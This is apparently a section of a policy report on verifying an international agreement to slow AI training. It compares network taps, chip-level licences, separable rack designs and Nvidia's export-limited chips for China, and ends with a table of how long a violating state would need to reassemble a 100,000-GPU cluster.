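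### Network taps

A network tap copies the data on a link without slowing it. Inspectors can use the copy to check what the chips were doing, which they can't learn from a limiter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. An auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and confirm that the operator handed over the original. In many such schemes, the auditor also reruns the work on a separate computer to check whether the model produced the declared output.

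Taps do not delay a violator, because the network stays fast and a government that left the agreement could start training at once. They do give other states a better chance of catching a violation while the taps are running.

Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap inside the data centre captures traffic at its own level of the network and traffic going to higher levels, but can miss traffic that stays at lower levels. In an NVL72, taps on the front ports would miss everything the GPUs exchange over NVLink.

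Tapping full-speed links also takes a lot of processing power. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested equipment for a 400-gigabit link. A server with 32 processor cores could hash large packets as fast as they arrived, but not very small ones. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card was too slow. Its hashing hardware levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice.

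Amodo estimates that the working method would need something like a two-rack-unit server on every link. An NVL72 has 72 scale-out ports, each twice as fast as the link in the test. Even one server per port would fill 144 rack units, about three times the height of the rack, and the 100,000-GPU cluster would need 100,000 of these servers. With 9,000-byte packets and 16-byte fingerprints, one busy 400-gigabit link would also produce about 7.6 terabytes of fingerprints to store each day. Amodo thinks programmable chips might make the device much smaller but has not yet tried them.

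Inspectors could avoid most of this expense by limiting a rack's bandwidth before tapping its traffic. A limit of 10 megabytes a second is one five-thousandth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link, and an ordinary computer could hash everything the rack sends at that rate.

Rival states would still have to trust the electronics. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* points out that researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and failed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft also by Cankaya, describes a design that operators could add to existing data centres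 and that would need less of this trust.

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers schemes that check whether chips are really doing inference. He would want at least one of three measures in place before he was confident that such a scheme would slow training much. One is wiping the cluster's memory every few minutes, which destroys hidden training progress. Reloading a three-terabyte model through a cap of 10 megabytes per second would take three and a half days, so a rack subject to both the cap and the wipes would need its own read-only copy of the model. Clymer knew of no demonstration that reached any of the thresholds he set for these measures.

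Progress since then has been uneven. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites Amodo's own review of the field. The review found significant progress on the algorithms, but rated the physical security of the equipment and methods for proving that taps are installed correctly as not on track. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years.

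### Licences in the chip

A chip-level licence is a signed code that a chip needs to keep running at full speed. A regulator could stop or slow the chips by no longer issuing codes, without opening a rack. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include licences built into firmware, which would reduce the need for inspectors on site. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could take less than two years to develop a secure processor that enforces such rules, and could then fit it to existing chips inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Nobody knows how long a state would need to break these protections. It might never succeed, or it might find one flaw that unlocks every chip of that type.

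### Racks designed to separate

The NVL72's switch trays already make its scale-up link removable. The link in the Delos Data server that GamesBeat describes would be even easier to reach, and the server shows that at least one company thinks a cabled scale-up network can compete.

An agreement would benefit from a link that inspectors can remove quickly but a violator can't quickly replace. Makers could pair each switch tray with its rack using a code that only the maker can sign, so hidden spares wouldn't work. This would slow repairs, because the maker would have to approve every replacement, and it would give the maker's home government a lot of power over other countries' racks.

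Regulators could also cap the size of a rack. A cap on the number of chips would weaken with each generation, because under the MIRI draft's method a GB300 GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s and a Vera Rubin GPU as about nine. A cap on computing capacity would force racks to hold fewer chips as chips improve. If the cap were the equivalent of 128 H100s, the size of Scher and Thiergart's pods, a rack could hold 50 GB300 GPUs but only 14 Vera Rubin GPUs. Those 14 would have about four terabytes of memory, enough for a six-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, with little room left for users' data. At 16 bits, the model alone would need 42 Vera Rubin GPUs.

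A cap is therefore easy for inspectors to check, but it would burden anyone who serves very large models and would not affect racks already in use. It would also conflict with commercial incentives, since Nvidia and its rivals compete by making the scale-up group larger.

A third design is a physical switch between a fast connection and a slow one. This would address some of Cankaya's concern about electronics, because an inspector can see that a cable is unplugged without having to trust a processor. Disconnecting most of the wires in an NVLink connection wouldn't make it slow enough, because a single pair carries 25 gigabytes a second, 2,500 times a cap of 10 megabytes a second. The slow setting would need a separate link, with the fast one fully disconnected.

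Such a switch could also make it easier to load models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading moves data only into the rack, whereas training also needs data to leave it. An optical link normally has separate fibres for sending and receiving. If inspectors left only the receiving fibre in place, the rack could take in a three-terabyte model in about 30 seconds at 800 gigabits a second but could not send anything back over that link. The fibre would have to come from a server that inspectors control, because if it came from another rack, an operator could link the racks in a one-way ring and train across them.

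Another connector in a fast link would weaken the signal, and analysts blamed signal loss for the end of the GB300's GPU socket. Slow links have signal strength to spare, so the switch would reduce performance least on connections between racks and most on those inside them.

### The chips Nvidia made for China

Nvidia has already made versions of its chips with slower links for the Chinese market. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of powerful chips whose links carried 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 and its H100 had 900. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 also limited to 400, which is the speed of eight of the H100's 18 links. A maker can evidently change the interconnect of an existing chip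 quickly when access to a large market depends on it.

These cuts were far too small to prevent training. A link of 400 gigabytes a second is 40,000 times as fast as a cap of 10 megabytes a second, and DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The episode shows that makers can vary the interconnect, but not that they could reduce it enough to matter and still have a product people would buy.

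Nvidia also designed its chips to fit the exact wording of the US export rule. When the United States replaced its limit on link speed with one on computing performance in October 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, which had full-speed links of 900 gigabytes a second and much less computing power. A rule on separability would probably meet the same response, so it would have to specify a required result, such as the largest group of chips that may stay connected after a given removal.

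Nvidia made these chips to keep selling to China. A rule requiring separable racks would give makers no such incentive, and any maker outside the agreement could advertise faster racks. Governments would have some leverage because the industry is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC does almost all the advanced packaging for frontier accelerators and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory. A few governments acting together could therefore impose a design on most new racks, although China's own chipmakers would be harder to reach.

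### The options side by side

The times in the table are for 400 technicians working on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB300 racks. They exclude transport and assume that the violator has recovered the stored parts or has equivalents.

| Option | Reassembly time | Cost to permitted uses | Dependence on the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks powered off under watch | Hours to two days | Everything stops | None |
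| Power shelves stored | 1–3 days | Everything stops | Low, several firms make them |
| Cooling units stored | Probably days | Everything stops | Low |
| Switch trays stored, fibres unplugged | 3–9 days | The largest models don't fit on a tray | High, only Nvidia makes the switch chips |
| Limiter box at the rack edge, fibres unplugged | 1–3 days | Small for chat, larger for agents and model loading | Low |
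| Limiter on each tray's DPU | Minutes, or 1–3 days if inspectors unplugged the other cards | As for the limiter box | High, it runs on Nvidia's card |
| Network taps | None | Small, but many devices at full speed | Low |
| Chip licences | Unknown | Small while licences continue | Complete |
| Smaller racks by rule | 1–3 days if the racks are unplugged from one another | Very large models run less efficiently | High, needs new products |
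| Physical switch to a slow link | Minutes per link, unless the fast parts are stored | As for the limiter box | High, needs new products |

An agreement could lengthen the short delay that the limiter provides by also putting the switches that connect the racks into storage. Reinstalling them would take roughly three to eight days. Each rack would keep NVLink and could still run the largest models. Inspectors would also have to store the transceivers from the compute trays and search for spares. Otherwise, a violator could wire the racks directly to one another.
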